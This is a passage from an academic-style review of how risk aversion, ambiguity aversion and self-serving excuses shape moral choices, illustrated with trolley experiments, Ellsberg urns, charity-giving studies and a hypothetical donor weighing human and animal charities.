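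On average, participants put the chance that the five would survive at 84 percent if a bystander diverted the trolley with a switch, but at 69 percent if she pushed a man off a footbridge. In the switch case, 55 percent judged the sacrifice to be the morally better choice, compared with 24 percent in the footbridge case. Psychologists often attribute this gap to an aversion to harming someone with one's own hands, but some participants may have rejected pushing the man because they doubted that his body would stop a trolley. The type of dilemma still mattered after Shou and colleagues took the survival estimates into account, so doubt explains only part of the gap.

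In a second experiment with 272 people, some participants read that outcomes "will" happen and others that they had a "100% chance" of happening. The numerical wording raised support for killing one to save five by 4 to 14 percentage points in the seven dilemmas with listed results. This suggests that doubts about the outcome affect people's choices and aren't just excuses made afterwards. *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, by Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, reports seven studies with 968 people in which intuition likewise overrode what participants were explicitly told an action would lead to.

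Disbelief could distort Yeo's results too. Yeo gave the sure rescue a "100% probability" of success, but it takes place in a furious storm on a ship of unknown capacity. A participant who thinks it is only 85 percent likely to work will expect it to save about 38 people on average, but if she accepts the stated odds for the risky rescue, she will still expect that one to save 45. She may then insist on the risky rescue to save more people, and Yeo would count her as risk-seeking.

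Uncertain outcomes also seem to make people less willing to sacrifice someone. Shou and colleagues report that when Kortenkamp and Moore changed "will" to "might" in an experiment, participants became more reluctant to approve of killing one person to save several. The participants may have given less weight to benefits that might not materialize, held more firmly to the norm against killing, or preferred to do nothing when in doubt. Researchers can separate these explanations with the CNI model, which estimates each influence independently. Gawronski and Ng list four British studies of uncertainty that used the model, with 1,100 participants in total.

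The CNI dilemmas contain uncertainty, however. In one, a hospital director can send an infected student home for treatment, which "involves a considerable risk that the virus will spread". A participant who thinks the virus is unlikely to spread has less reason to keep the student in quarantine, even if the virus is deadly. She will seem less sensitive to consequences, although she may care about them as much as other participants do.

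### A risk-averse donor

The philosopher Lara Buchak argued in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that risk aversion can be rational. Expected utility theory can explain why a captain prefers the sure rescue only by supposing that saving 50 people is less than 50/45 times as good as saving 45. But the captain may value every life equally and still care more about avoiding total failure than about achieving total success. Buchak's theory allows for this by giving the better outcome a weight that can be lower than its probability. For an option with two possible outcomes, the formula is:

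value = worse outcome + *r*(*p*) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Here *p* is the probability of the better outcome and *r* reflects the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the person is risk-averse. The captain's risky rescue is then worth 0.9² × 50 = 40.5 lives, which is less than the sure rescue's 45. Buchak thinks rational people can differ in how much weight they give to the worse outcome, just as they can differ in what they value.

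Defenders of expected utility theory reply that such a person will not be consistent over time. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of calm weather, in which case all 50 islanders will survive. If there is a storm, the captain must choose between saving 20 for sure and taking a 50 percent chance of saving all 50. The table uses the *p*² weighting.

| Plan for a storm | Value before she knows the weather | Value once the storm arrives |
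|---|---|---|
| Save 20 for sure | 20 + 0.5² × 30 = 27.5 | 20 |
| Gamble on saving all 50 | 0.75² × 50 ≈ 28.1 | 0.5² × 50 = 12.5 |

The captain sets out intending to gamble, then changes her mind when the storm arrives, even though she had planned for that storm. A captain who maximizes the expected number of survivors would gamble at both points. Buchak's defenders can say that a risk-averse captain should resolve to stick to her plan, or foresee that she will change her mind. But if she foresees it and can't prevent it, she must settle for a plan she considers worse. This is a real drawback of risk aversion, though a captain who cares enough about avoiding disaster might accept it. The dispute also leaves it unclear whether an AI that corrected people's risk aversion would be fixing a mistake or overriding one of their values.

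If the $100 donor applies the *p*² weighting to her moral doubt, her choice reverses. She has 0.3 credence in the animals-too view, so the animal charity's risk-weighted value is 0.3² × 400 = 36. The human charity is worth 100 on both views, so she gives the human charity everything.

Her choice is now the same as under My Favorite Theory. Under both rules, she happens to switch to the animal charity at a credence of 0.5, since 0.5² × 400 = 100. If the animal charity were worth 2,500 instead of 400 on the animals-too view, she would switch at a credence of 0.2. At her actual credence of 0.3, its risk-weighted value would be 225 and she would give it everything, while a follower of My Favorite Theory would still give everything to the charity for people. An experimenter who tested only moderate stakes could therefore mistake a risk-averse donor for someone who acts only on the view they find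 most likely.

Risk aversion can also lead to compromise. Suppose the donor rescales her views in Lockhart's way, so that each charity scores 1 on the view that favors it and 0 on the other, and neither is a safe choice. With the *p*² weighting, giving everything to people is worth 0.7² = 0.49, and giving everything to animals is worth 0.09. An even split is worth 0.5 whichever view is right, and no other division does better. She would therefore give $50 to each charity, whereas under proportional splitting she would give $70 to people and $30 to animals.

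### Risk about facts and risk about values

Someone who avoids risk when unsure of the facts doesn't necessarily avoid it when unsure which standard of value is correct. *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty* (Dietrich and Jabarian, 2018) distinguishes attitudes to the first kind of risk, called empirical risk, from attitudes to the second, called normative risk.

Dietrich (2019), in *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty*, gives an example in which someone has a credence of 0.5 in each of two moral views. Both views are risk-averse and value an even chance of 4 or 0 at only 1, instead of the average of 2. She compares two options:

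- **Option A** has a known outcome, but it is worth 4 on one view and 0 on the other.
- **Option B** leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. Both views agree that one outcome is worth 4 and the other 0.

In both cases she has an even chance of achieving 4 or 0. With option A the risk comes from her moral doubt, and with option B it comes from the facts. Four versions of the expected-value rule treat the options differently:

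| Version of the rule | Option A (normative risk) | Option B (empirical risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule: penalizes only empirical risk | 2 | 1 |
| Penalizes neither | 2 | 2 |
| Penalizes both | 1 | 1 |
| Penalizes only normative risk | 1 | 2 |

The standard rule first takes each view's rating of an option. Under each view, option B rates only 1 because the gamble counts against it. The rule then averages the ratings without any further penalty, so option A gets the full 2. The rule is therefore neutral about normative risk, even when the person is certain that risk aversion is correct.

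Dietrich and Jabarian conditionally defend a version that applies the person's own beliefs about risk to both kinds of uncertainty. In this example, this version penalizes both options. The four versions are guaranteed to agree only if she is certain that a gamble is worth exactly the average value of its outcomes.

Their proposal fits MacAskill and Ord's view that moral and factual uncertainty should be treated the same way. But some reasons for caution in the captain's case don't apply to the donor. The captain may choose the sure rescue because she doesn't know how the islanders feel about risk. The donor is unsure whether animals matter, and learning how people feel about risk wouldn't settle how she should handle that uncertainty. Solidarity among people in danger is also hard to apply to her case, because she is weighing two moral views rather than the fates of two islanders. A duty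 to avoid the worst outcome applies more easily, if she can compare how bad the outcomes are across her views.

In the experiments by Yeo, Ryazanov and colleagues, and Shou and colleagues, people were unsure what would happen, not which moral view was right. So we can't assume that people treat moral doubt the way they treat an uncertain rescue. Even when only the outcomes were uncertain, Ryazanov and colleagues found different patterns for lives and money.

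A direct test would give the same person a factual gamble and a moral one with matching odds and stakes. The $100 donor could first choose between the human charity and a medical project for people, which has a 30 percent chance of doing four times as much good and otherwise does nothing. She would then choose between the human charity and the animal charity. If she accepts the medical gamble and rejects the animal charity, she may be especially averse to moral risk, or she may dislike unknown odds. The experimenter can tell her the odds of the medical project, but she has to judge for herself how likely it is that animals matter.

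## Unknown probabilities in moral choices

The $100 donor puts her credence in the animals-too view at 0.3, but she might not be able to say why it isn't 0.2 or 0.4. Economists call a probability *ambiguous* when the evidence isn't enough to determine its value. Many people show *ambiguity aversion*, which means they prefer options with known probabilities to options with unknown ones. This could be why a donor accepts the medical gamble but rejects the animal charity.

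As with risk, the evidence is indirect, because the experiments made people unsure about outcomes, not about moral views.

### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. You name a color, draw a ball from either urn, and win money if the color matches. Most people don't mind which color they bet on, but they prefer to draw from the urn with the known proportion. *Representing Attitudes Towards Ambiguity in Hilbert Space* (2019) reports a test with 200 people, in which 82 percent preferred that urn when betting on one color and 84 percent when betting on the other.

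*An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2022) gives a clearer version of the puzzle. The known urn holds 49 white and 51 red balls, and the unknown urn holds 100 balls, each either green or yellow. A player can win $10 by betting on white, green or yellow. If she chooses white to get the best chance of winning, she must think that green and yellow each have at most a 49 percent chance. Those chances add up to at most 98 percent, but they should add up to 100 because every ball in the unknown urn is green or yellow, so no single probability fits her choice.

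She could also do better by tossing a coin to decide between green and yellow. Her chance of winning would then be 0.5 whatever the mixture, compared with 0.49 for white. If the urn held 80 green balls and 20 yellow ones, for example, her chance would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Howard Raiffa made this argument in 1961. People who still choose white may not have thought of tossing a coin, or may not have followed the reasoning through.

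*Risk, ambiguity and quantum decision theory* (2007) describes ambiguity aversion as a reluctance to act on inferior knowledge, which people notice only when they can compare it with something they know better. The donor can make this comparison because the human charity is worth 100 on both of her views, so its value doesn't depend on her credences.

### When a credence is a range

Suppose the donor can say only that her credence in the animals-too view lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The animal charity's expected choiceworthiness then lies between 0.2 × 400 = 80 and 0.4 × 400 = 160. If she considers only the worst credence in that range, 0.2, she values the animal charity at 80 and gives everything to the human charity.

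A less extreme rule, called *α-maxmin*, gives weight α to the worst expected value in the range and 1 − α to the best. A person is ambiguity-averse if her α is above 0.5.

| α (weight on the worst case) | Value of animal charity | Donor's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | Animal charity |
| 0.6 | 112 | Animal charity |
| 0.75 | 100 | Tie |
| 1 | 80 | Human charity |

A mildly ambiguity-averse donor would therefore still choose the animal charity. Ambiguity aversion changes her choice only if it is strong or her range of probabilities is wide.

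It can also produce a compromise. Suppose she rescales her views in Lockhart's way, so that each view scores one charity 1 and the other 0, and her credence in the animals-too view could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. Giving everything to people is then worth at least 0.4, and giving everything to animals is worth at least 0.3. An even split is worth 0.5 at any credence, so a donor who looks only at the worst case would give $50 to each.

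A vague moral credence may not be like an unknown urn. The urn has a definite composition, which anyone could find by counting the balls. The donor may have a definite degree of confidence that she can't identify by introspection, or the arguments she has heard may not support any definite degree. She lacks grounds for a precise number, as Ellsberg's player does, only in the second case.

Formal models usually leave this problem out. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which describes how an AI system might act on several moral theories, assumes fixed credences that add up to one. It suggests taking them from the designer's beliefs or from a survey of the people affected. A survey that asked each person for one number would not show whether they had a range in mind.

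### Dilemmas with vague odds

In two experiments published in 2023, Song, Shou and colleagues, in *Moral judgments under uncertainty*, gave American adults seven dilemmas about killing one person to save five. All were impersonal, like diverting a trolley with a switch. Participants ranked three options from most to least morally preferred. In one version, the options were:

- do nothing, and five people will certainly die;
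- kill one person, which leaves a 20 percent chance that the five die;
- kill one person, which leaves a 10–30 percent chance that the five die.

Other participants saw the same odds stated as chances of survival (80 percent, or 70–90 percent). The first experiment, with 549 people, also included versions in which the precise odds were 50 percent. In the second experiment, with 355 people, the five had an 80 percent chance of dying even if the participant killed the one. The vague range in that experiment was either 20 or 40 percentage points wide.

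The table shows the odds that a typical participant ranked the vague option above the precise one. The figures for the first experiment come from the versions with a 20-point range.

| Experiment | Odds described as chances of survival | Odds described as chances of death |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
| Second | 1.1 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

In the second experiment, the odds of choosing the vague option also depended on the width of the range. They were about 13 to 1 when the range was 40 points wide and 0.8 to 1 when it was 20 points wide. These figures make the preference look more widespread than it was, because participants differed greatly. By a standard approximation, odds of 2.2 to 1 and 10 to 1 for a typical participant correspond to about 59 and 73 percent of all choices.

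People do the opposite with Ellsberg's urns. The result is less surprising for losses, because several studies with money have found that people prefer unknown odds when they stand to lose, and Song and colleagues had predicted the same for deaths. They had also predicted ambiguity aversion when the wording was about survival, but didn't find it.

Song and colleagues suggest that responses about lives are noisier than responses about money because people value lives in more varied ways, with some treating a life as beyond any trade. Noise might hide an aversion to vague odds, but it wouldn't create a strong preference for them. Participants may have hoped for the better end of the range, but hope alone wouldn't explain why the preference differed between wordings. If the precise option leaves an 80 percent chance that five people die, "60–100 percent" might turn out to mean 60. "0–40 percent"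 survival offers the same hope, yet people who read the survival wording showed no clear preference. Because the preference depends so much on wording, it is a poor guide to what people think is right.

The second experiment also found that people preferred killing the one person to doing nothing, even though both led to five deaths on average. Song and colleagues call this a commission bias, a tendency to favor action. It could also be a taste for risk, since doing nothing kills exactly five people, while acting kills one person with a probability of 0.2 and six with a probability of 0.8. If so, it differs from the pattern in the disease problem, where describing outcomes as deaths made people more willing to gamble. Here that wording made them less willing. The odds in favor of the precise gamble over doing nothing were 2.6 to 1, compared with 4.7 to 1 under the survival wording.

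By contrast, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *Moral Decisions Under Risk and Uncertainty*, found an aversion to uncertainty similar to the usual one when they adapted Ellsberg's problem to saving lives and treating illness. Their conference abstract gives no figures, so it is hard to say how strong the aversion was. Both results could be right, because choosing between rescues is closer to betting on an urn than choosing between ways of killing someone is.

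### Charities with hard-to-quantify effects

A donor to a real charity rarely knows the odds that her money will help. Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes (2022) compared two types of charity in *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving*. The "sure-thing" charities provide deworming drugs, cash transfers and malaria nets, which are very likely to reach people. The "probabilistic" charities try to prevent pandemics, nuclear war and disasters caused by AI. Their chance of success is small and hard to quantify, so the study can't separate the effects of risk and ambiguity. A separate group of 101 people agreed that the probabilistic charities were less likely to succeed and that their chance of success was harder to quantify.

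The main study recruited 1,506 people, representative of the British population, and kept the 1,245 who passed its checks. Participants first earned 75 pence by filling in questionnaires and could give any of it to either a sure-thing charity or a probabilistic one. Only 36 percent gave anything, and 84.7 percent of those donors chose the sure-thing charity. Later, each participant could give some of their further earnings to a single charity picked at random. This time, 36.3 percent of those shown a sure-thing charity gave, compared with 22.8 percent of those shown a probabilistic one.

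People favored the sure-thing charities in both tasks, but much more strongly in the first, where they saw the two types side by side. Probabilistic charities received 15 percent of the gifts in that task and would have received about 39 percent in the second if equal numbers of people had seen each type. This fits the idea that people mind poor knowledge most when they can compare it with better knowledge. But a slight preference is enough to decide a choice between two charities, so the gap doesn't prove that the comparison strengthened anyone's aversion.

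Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes expected ambiguity-averse people to favor the sure-thing charities. To measure ambiguity aversion, they asked participants to price bets on a known and an unknown urn. By this measure, 34.4 percent were ambiguity-averse, 46.6 percent were neutral and 19.0 percent preferred ambiguity. These attitudes didn't predict which charity people chose, and neither did risk aversion, empathy, optimism or skill with numbers. The result for ambiguity is fairly precise. If one donor marked down the unknown urn by five points more than another on a 25-point price scale, the data are compatible with her being anywhere from 3 percentage points less likely to 6 points more likely to choose the probabilistic charity.

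Of the seven traits tested, only one predicted which type of charity people supported. Participants whose accounts of past giving suggested purely altruistic motives were relatively more willing to give to probabilistic charities, though only in the single-charity task. This makes sense if they cared about expected impact rather than the pleasure of giving. However, the effect is too weak to remain statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

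The urn task may be a poor measure of how people feel about unknown odds outside the laboratory. The charities also differed in ways other than their odds. Someone who gives to malaria nets instead of preventing nuclear war may care more about people in need today. People can also use unknown odds as an excuse not to give. Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes found that people who chose a probabilistic charity tended to think it had more impact, so their choices may have reflected beliefs about impact more than attitudes to ambiguity.

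### Caution on behalf of others

In spring 2009, the British government had to decide whether to spend £1.2 billion, about 1 percent of that year's health budget, on preparing for a new strain of swine flu. Rowe and Voorhoeve (2018) begin *Egalitarianism under severe uncertainty* with this decision. They think it is permissible for officials who can't assign precise probabilities to be cautious on other people's behalf, and to make some sacrifice to avoid unknown odds.

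The case for caution assumes that people don't have to invent a probability the evidence doesn't support. Without a precise probability, an option has a range of expected values. It then seems reasonable to give extra weight to the bottom of the range.

Suppose Ann will go blind without treatment. Her lifetime well-being will be 80 if she is cured and 50 if she isn't. A familiar treatment has a 50 percent chance of curing her, so its expected value is 65. A new treatment's chance of success is somewhere between 25 and 75 percent, so its expected value is between 57.5 and 72.5. With an α of 0.6, the new treatment is worth 0.6 × 57.5 + 0.4 × 72.5 = 63.5, which is 1.5 less than the familiar one because its odds are unknown.

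Rowe and Voorhoeve treat this loss as a burden that can be shared unfairly. On their egalitarian theory, we should improve people's prospects and how their lives turn out, and reduce inequality in both. If Ann gets the new treatment and another patient, Bea, gets the familiar one, Ann's prospects are worse, although nobody has shown that she is less likely to be cured.

Caution and equality can also conflict. Suppose one new treatment will cure either Ann or Bea, but not both, and another will cure both or neither. Nobody knows the odds for either treatment, but each woman's own prospects are the same under both. Equality is a reason to choose the treatment that cures both or neither, while caution is a reason to choose the one that is certain to cure one woman, because it removes the unknown chance that both go blind. Rowe and Voorhoeve allow either choice. Aversion to unknown odds likewise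 counts against the captain's solidarity argument for letting everyone live or die together.

Their argument about burdens doesn't apply to the $100 donor. She knows exactly what each charity will achieve, so her vague credence doesn't worsen any person's or any hen's prospects. She can still appeal to the more general claim that she needn't invent a precise number and may be cautious without one.

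### Jabarian's two-stage objection

Jabarian (2019), in *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion*, argues that avoiding unknown odds can leave a patient with worse prospects for no gain. In one case, a patient named Ann needs two doses, and for each one her doctor can use a familiar medicine or a new one. Jabarian models the familiar medicine as an urn that is half red balls and half black, and the new one as an urn with an unknown share of red balls. The doctor draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and Ann is cured if the colors match.

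If a share *p* of the balls in the unknown urn are red, two draws from it match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This equals 0.5 + 2(*p* − 0.5)², which is never below 0.5.

| Share of red balls in unknown urn | Both draws from known urn | One draw from each | Both draws from unknown urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% | 52% |
| 75% | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

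Few medicines work like this, but the same arithmetic applies whenever two things have to match. For example, two strangers from the same town are more likely to share a blood type if one type, whichever it is, is much more common there than the others. A doctor who avoids unknown odds on principle would draw twice from the known urn, even though drawing twice from the unknown urn can only improve Ann's chances.

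Rowe and Voorhoeve can answer this version of the objection because they say that aversion to unknown odds is permissible, while Jabarian targets a principle that requires it. Their rule also gives the right answer if the doctor applies it to the treatment as a whole. If the share of red balls is between 25 and 75 percent, two draws from the unknown urn match with a probability between 0.5 and 0.625, which is worth at least 0.5 whatever her α. Jabarian and Lazarus (2022), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, acknowledge that α-maxmin can't favor the known urn here if she realizes that both balls come from the same urn.

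Jabarian also considers a case that is harder to answer, in which the doctor chooses the second dose after seeing the result of the first. With an α of 0.6, she values the plan of drawing twice from the unknown urn at 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.55, so she starts with that urn. If the first ball is red, her chance of drawing another red one is between 0.25 and 0.75, which she values at 0.45. She therefore switches to the known urn, which gives Ann exactly a 0.5 chance of a cure. The doctor has abandoned a plan that she preferred and that gave Ann at least that chance. Like the risk-averse captain, she could resolve to stick to her plan, but the rule doesn't require this.

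Jabarian also doubts that an official is entitled to impose her own caution on a whole population. The urn results from Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes lend some support to this doubt, since about two-thirds of their British participants were not ambiguity-averse.

People do make the mistake that Jabarian describes. Jabarian and Lazarus offered 708 Americans bets that could pay $3 and asked how much money they would accept in place of each bet. About 55 percent valued a bet on one draw from an urn with known contents, which had a 50 percent chance of winning, more than a bet that two draws from an urn with unknown contents would match in color. On average, they valued the known bet at $1.18 and the unknown one at $1.01.

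Confusion doesn't seem to explain why people avoid the unknown urn. One group of 179 participants also priced two-draw bets on urns with partly known contents. They offered about $0.99 on average when between 40 and 60 of the 100 balls were red, and $2.08 when at least 95 were, so they acted as if they knew an urn with a more uneven mix was better. Yet they avoided the fully unknown urn as much as everyone else did. Jabarian and Lazarus conclude that people avoid ambiguity for its own sake.

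Other explanations are possible. People who disliked the unknown urn more also tended to dislike a two-stage bet with known odds more (a correlation of 0.95), so they may have been avoiding complexity. Participants also valued a bet on two draws matching about the same whether both draws came from one unknown urn or from two that were filled separately. Only the single urn guarantees at least a 50 percent chance of a match, so some people may have thought that its contents could change between draws.

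### Telling ambiguity from risk in moral doubt

None of these experiments shows how people react when a moral credence is itself ambiguous. To find out, a researcher could ask the donor for the lowest and highest credences she considers reasonable for the animals-too view, and then vary how much good the animal charity does on that view. Suppose she says 0.2 and 0.4, and her best single guess is 0.3. The table shows how much the animal charity must be worth before she prefers it to the human charity, which is worth 100.

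| How she decides | Range 0.2 to 0.4 | Range 0.28 to 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes expected choiceworthiness at 0.3 | 333 | 333 |
| Looks only at the worst credence | 500 | 357 |
| Is risk-averse, with the *p*² weighting, at 0.3 | 1,111 | 1,111 |

At a value of 400, the ambiguity-averse donor and the risk-averse donor would both choose the human charity, so a single gift isn't enough to distinguish them. If further reflection narrowed each donor's range of credences without moving her best guess, only the ambiguity-averse donor would switch to the animal charity. But it is hard to find arguments that make people surer of their credence without also raising or lowering it.

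## Moral doubt as an excuse, expert advice and real stakes

In the examples so far, the donor gives away the whole $100 and only has to decide who gets it. Most real donors can also keep the money, so doubt can serve as an excuse. A donor who already wants to keep her $100 can justify it by saying that animals may not matter. According to the self-serving account, people often exploit uncertainty in this way. Economists use the term *moral wiggle room* for uncertainty that lets people act selfishly while still feeling or looking moral.

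A donor who merely dislikes risk or unknown odds should discount an uncertain donation by the same proportion whether the alternative is another donation or money for herself. If she is using the uncertainty as an excuse, she will discount the donation more when she could keep the money.

### Separating excuses from caution

People may give less to a charity with uncertain results because an uncertain donation is worth less, or they may use the uncertainty as an excuse. In 2015, the economist Christine Exley devised a way to separate these two reasons. *Ambiguity and Excuse-Driven Behavior in Charitable Giving* (Garcia, Massoni and Villeval, 2019) extended her method from known odds to unknown ones.

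Suppose a participant considers €10 for herself as good as €20 for a charity. The experimenters offer a 50 percent chance of the €20 donation and look for the sure donation she considers equally good. If it is €9, she values the gamble at 45 percent of the full donation. They then look for the amount of money for herself that she considers as good as the same gamble. If uncertainty is her only reason for valuing the gamble below the full donation, this amount should be 45 percent of €10, or €4.50. If it is €3.60, she now values the gamble at only 36 percent of the full donation. The drop of nine percentage points suggests that she is using the uncertainty as an excuse to choose money for herself.

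The opposite should happen when the gamble would pay *her* and the alternative is a sure donation, because overrating her own chances then gives her a reason not to donate. No single attitude to risk would explain both pessimism about the charity's gamble and optimism about her own.

Garcia and colleagues recruited 200 people, mostly students, for a laboratory experiment near Lyon. Participants picked one of three charities and worked through 13 lists of choices, knowing that two of their choices would count for real. The gambles had a 50 percent chance of winning, an unknown chance between 25 and 75 percent, or a completely unknown chance. The table shows how much each gamble was worth, as a percentage of the full prize, to the 178 participants who answered the first list consistently. It combines the two kinds of unknown odds, which gave similar results.

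| Who the gamble pays | Who the sure alternative pays | Known odds | Unknown odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 47% | 43% |
| Participant | Charity | 75% | 73% |
| Charity | Charity | 45% | 40% |
| Charity | Participant | 36% | 33% |

Participants' valuations of gambles shifted in their own favor. They valued a gamble on their own money about 28 points more highly when the alternative was a donation, and a gamble for the charity about nine points less when the alternative was money for themselves.

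Garcia and colleagues had expected unknown odds to make a better excuse than known odds, because people can choose which odds to believe in. But the extra markdown for selfish reasons was about as large with known odds as with unknown ones. Participants also marked down unknown odds by four to six points when they and the charity weren't competing for money, which is ordinary ambiguity aversion.

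The evidence about gambles for the charity is weaker than the table suggests. Seventy-one participants never gave up €10 for the charity, even when it would have received €30, so nobody knows how large a donation would have persuaded them. Garcia and colleagues assumed in their calculations that €30 would have been enough. Suppose one of these participants would have needed €60. A €30 donation is then worth about €5 to her, and a 50 percent chance of it about €2.50. Because the calculations treat the €30 donation as worth €10 to her, she would appear to value the gamble at 25 percent of the certain donation and to be making excuses, when she just doesn't care much about the charity.

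Without these 71 people, the nine-point gap for known odds shrinks to less than three points and the gap for unknown odds to about one, and neither is statistically significant. But leaving them out may remove the people most inclined to make excuses, so the true effect could be larger. The effect on gambles for participants' own money remains substantial either way, at 17 points for known odds and 21 for unknown odds. People seem readier to exaggerate what a donation might cost them than to exaggerate the chance that it won't help.

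A researcher could use the same method to study moral doubt. Suppose a donor would give up $40 to send $100 to the human charity. When she chooses between charities, she values $100 for animals the same as $80 for people. She should then be willing to give up about $32 to send $100 to the animal charity. If she will give up only $20, her doubts about animals account for $8 of the $20 gap between the two charities, and the other $12 may be an excuse.

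### Looking only for convenient information

People can also keep an excuse by avoiding information. In a 2007 experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang, participants didn't know whether the option that paid them more would hurt another player. They could find out for free, but most of those who behaved selfishly chose not to.

Spiekermann and Weiss (2016) argue in *Objective and Subjective Compliance* that ignorance has no special appeal. In that game, information could only make participants' duties more demanding. On their view, people should be just as eager to seek information that might lighten their duties as to avoid information that might add to them.

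In their example, an employer believes that a departing worker deserves a bonus for good work. She can ask two clients for a reference. One is the worker's friend, who will reply only with good news, and the other is an enemy, who will reply only with bad news. Either may fail to reply even when they have such news. If the employer asks only the enemy, she may learn that she owes a smaller bonus. If she hears nothing, she carries on as before.

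Asking only the worker's enemy helps the employer only if her duty depends on what she believes and stays the same until she is nearly certain. Strictly, the enemy's silence is weak evidence that the worker did well, so it should raise the bonus slightly. If the employer adjusted the bonus to every change in her beliefs, she would gain nothing on average by asking only the enemy.

Spiekermann and Weiss tested this with 48 pairs of participants in Cologne. One person in each pair decided how to divide €20 with the other, who had done either well or badly in a quiz. In an earlier survey, the most common opinion was that a high performer should get €10 and a low performer €5. The deciders learned this and committed to a gift for each type of partner. If they never found out which type they had, their partner would get the average of the two.

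Deciders learned only then that they could open up to two envelopes, one silver and one gold. The silver envelope might reveal that the partner was a low performer, and the gold one that the partner was a high performer. The envelope that matched the partner's actual performance had a 50 percent chance of containing this information. The table shows what this meant for someone who had committed to the gifts from the survey.

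| Envelopes opened | Chance of owing €5 | Chance of owing €7.50 | Chance of owing €10 | Average amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0% | €7.50 |
| Silver only | 25% | 75% | 0% | €6.88 |
| Gold only | 0% | 75% | 25% | €8.13 |
| Both | 25% | 50% | 25% | €7.50 |

Of the 30 deciders who had committed to giving high performers more, 43 percent opened only a silver envelope, about three times as many as opened only a gold one, and 30 percent opened both. Another 17 had promised the same amount to either type, so they had no money at stake. Most of them opened both envelopes, and hardly any opened only a silver one. One participant explained that opening only the silver envelope allowed a larger payoff without a bad conscience.

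The result shows that people will exploit a rule like this, but the experimenters imposed it. Deciders couldn't change their promised gifts, so opening only a silver envelope was also the one way left to keep more money. Some may have done so to escape a promise they regretted, with little thought for their conscience.

Spiekermann and Weiss used the survey to settle what was fair, so the deciders were unsure about a fact. They point to a 2000 experiment by James Konow as a test of the case where people bend their beliefs about which rule of fairness applies, which is closer to moral uncertainty.

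The same temptation can arise with moral arguments. Suppose the diner has a credence of 0.6 that animals matter, and gives up steak because he follows My Favorite Theory. He then finds an essay arguing that animals don't matter. He expects a 40 percent chance that reading it will lower his credence to 0.45, and a 60 percent chance that he will find it unconvincing and raise his credence to 0.7. These average out at 0.6, as they should if he is being honest with himself. But reading the essay gives him a 40 percent chance of being permitted to eat steak again and no chance of acquiring a new duty.

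If he instead skipped steak on a share of evenings equal to his credence, he would expect to skip 0.4 × 45 + 0.6 × 70 = 60 percent of them, the same as before. So My Favorite Theory gives him a selfish reason to read the essay, while proportional splitting doesn't. This practical drawback of My Favorite Theory doesn't depend on comparing stakes across moral views.

### When people disagree about what is right

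Disagreement about morality might give people a better excuse than doubt about facts. In *Partial Norms*, D'Adda, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2019) tested what people do when a social norm is in dispute. They gave one person in each pair €10 and doubled whatever that person passed to the other. It isn't obvious what a decent person would do, because giving all €10 produces the most money overall, giving €3 leaves both players with nearly equal amounts, and giving €5 splits the original sum equally.

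Before playing, participants saw what some earlier participants had considered the right gift. The researchers had selected these opinions to show agreement on a fairly generous gift, agreement on a very small one, or wide disagreement. The table shows the results for the 152 people who made the decisions.

| Opinions shown | Average gift considered right | Variance of opinions | Average gift made |
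|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on a generous gift | €4.32 | 0.78 | €2.92 |
| Agreement on a small gift | €0.63 | 0.80 | €1.52 |
| Disagreement | €4.18 | 6.56 | €2.79 |

People gave much less when others thought a small gift was right. Disagreement about the right amount didn't significantly change the average gift, but it made gifts vary more. D'Adda and colleagues had predicted this. In their model, a disputed norm has less influence, so people rely more on their own values, which may be more or less generous than the norm.

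On the self-serving account, people should give less when others disagree. The share of people who gave anything was 92 percent when others agreed on a generous gift and 82 percent when they disagreed, but this is only weak evidence of a real difference. The experiment was also too small to rule out a sizeable fall in the average gift, since the data are compatible with anything from about €0.95 less to €0.70 more. Still, the average did not fall noticeably, and it should have if most people were looking for an excuse.

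This is closer to moral uncertainty than an unknown quiz result is, because everyone knew exactly what each gift would do. But D'Adda and colleagues studied disagreement between people and deliberately set aside the doubts a person might have herself. A participant could be certain that €5 was right while knowing that others disagreed. If someone's moral doubt is about what her society considers correct, such disagreement is almost the same thing as her doubt, but for everyone else it is at most a reason to be less sure.

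In February 2026, Fenley and Segovia registered a more direct test, *The Impact of Uncertainty on Norm Compliance in Pro-Social Behavior*. They ask whether people share less money when unsure what others consider appropriate, and whether information about others' expectations changes this.

### When doubt makes people more generous

Uncertainty can also make people kinder. In *Uncertainty about the impact of social decisions increases prosocial behavior* (2018), Kappes, Nussberger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of doubt about harming someone. *Outcome uncertainty* is doubt about whether an action will cause a bad outcome, such as whether going to work with flu will infect a colleague. *Impact uncertainty* is doubt about how badly the outcome would affect the other person, such as whether an infected colleague would become mildly or dangerously ill.

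Kappes and colleagues suspected that the two kinds of uncertainty have opposite effects. They reasoned that if an action may cause no harm, people can tell themselves they probably won't be responsible for any, but if the question is how much someone will suffer, they think about that person and become protective. An earlier experiment with real electric shocks had suggested this. Participants chose between different amounts of money and different numbers of shocks, either for themselves or for a stranger. Most were more reluctant to shock the stranger, and many explained that they knew what they could bear themselves but not what the other person could.

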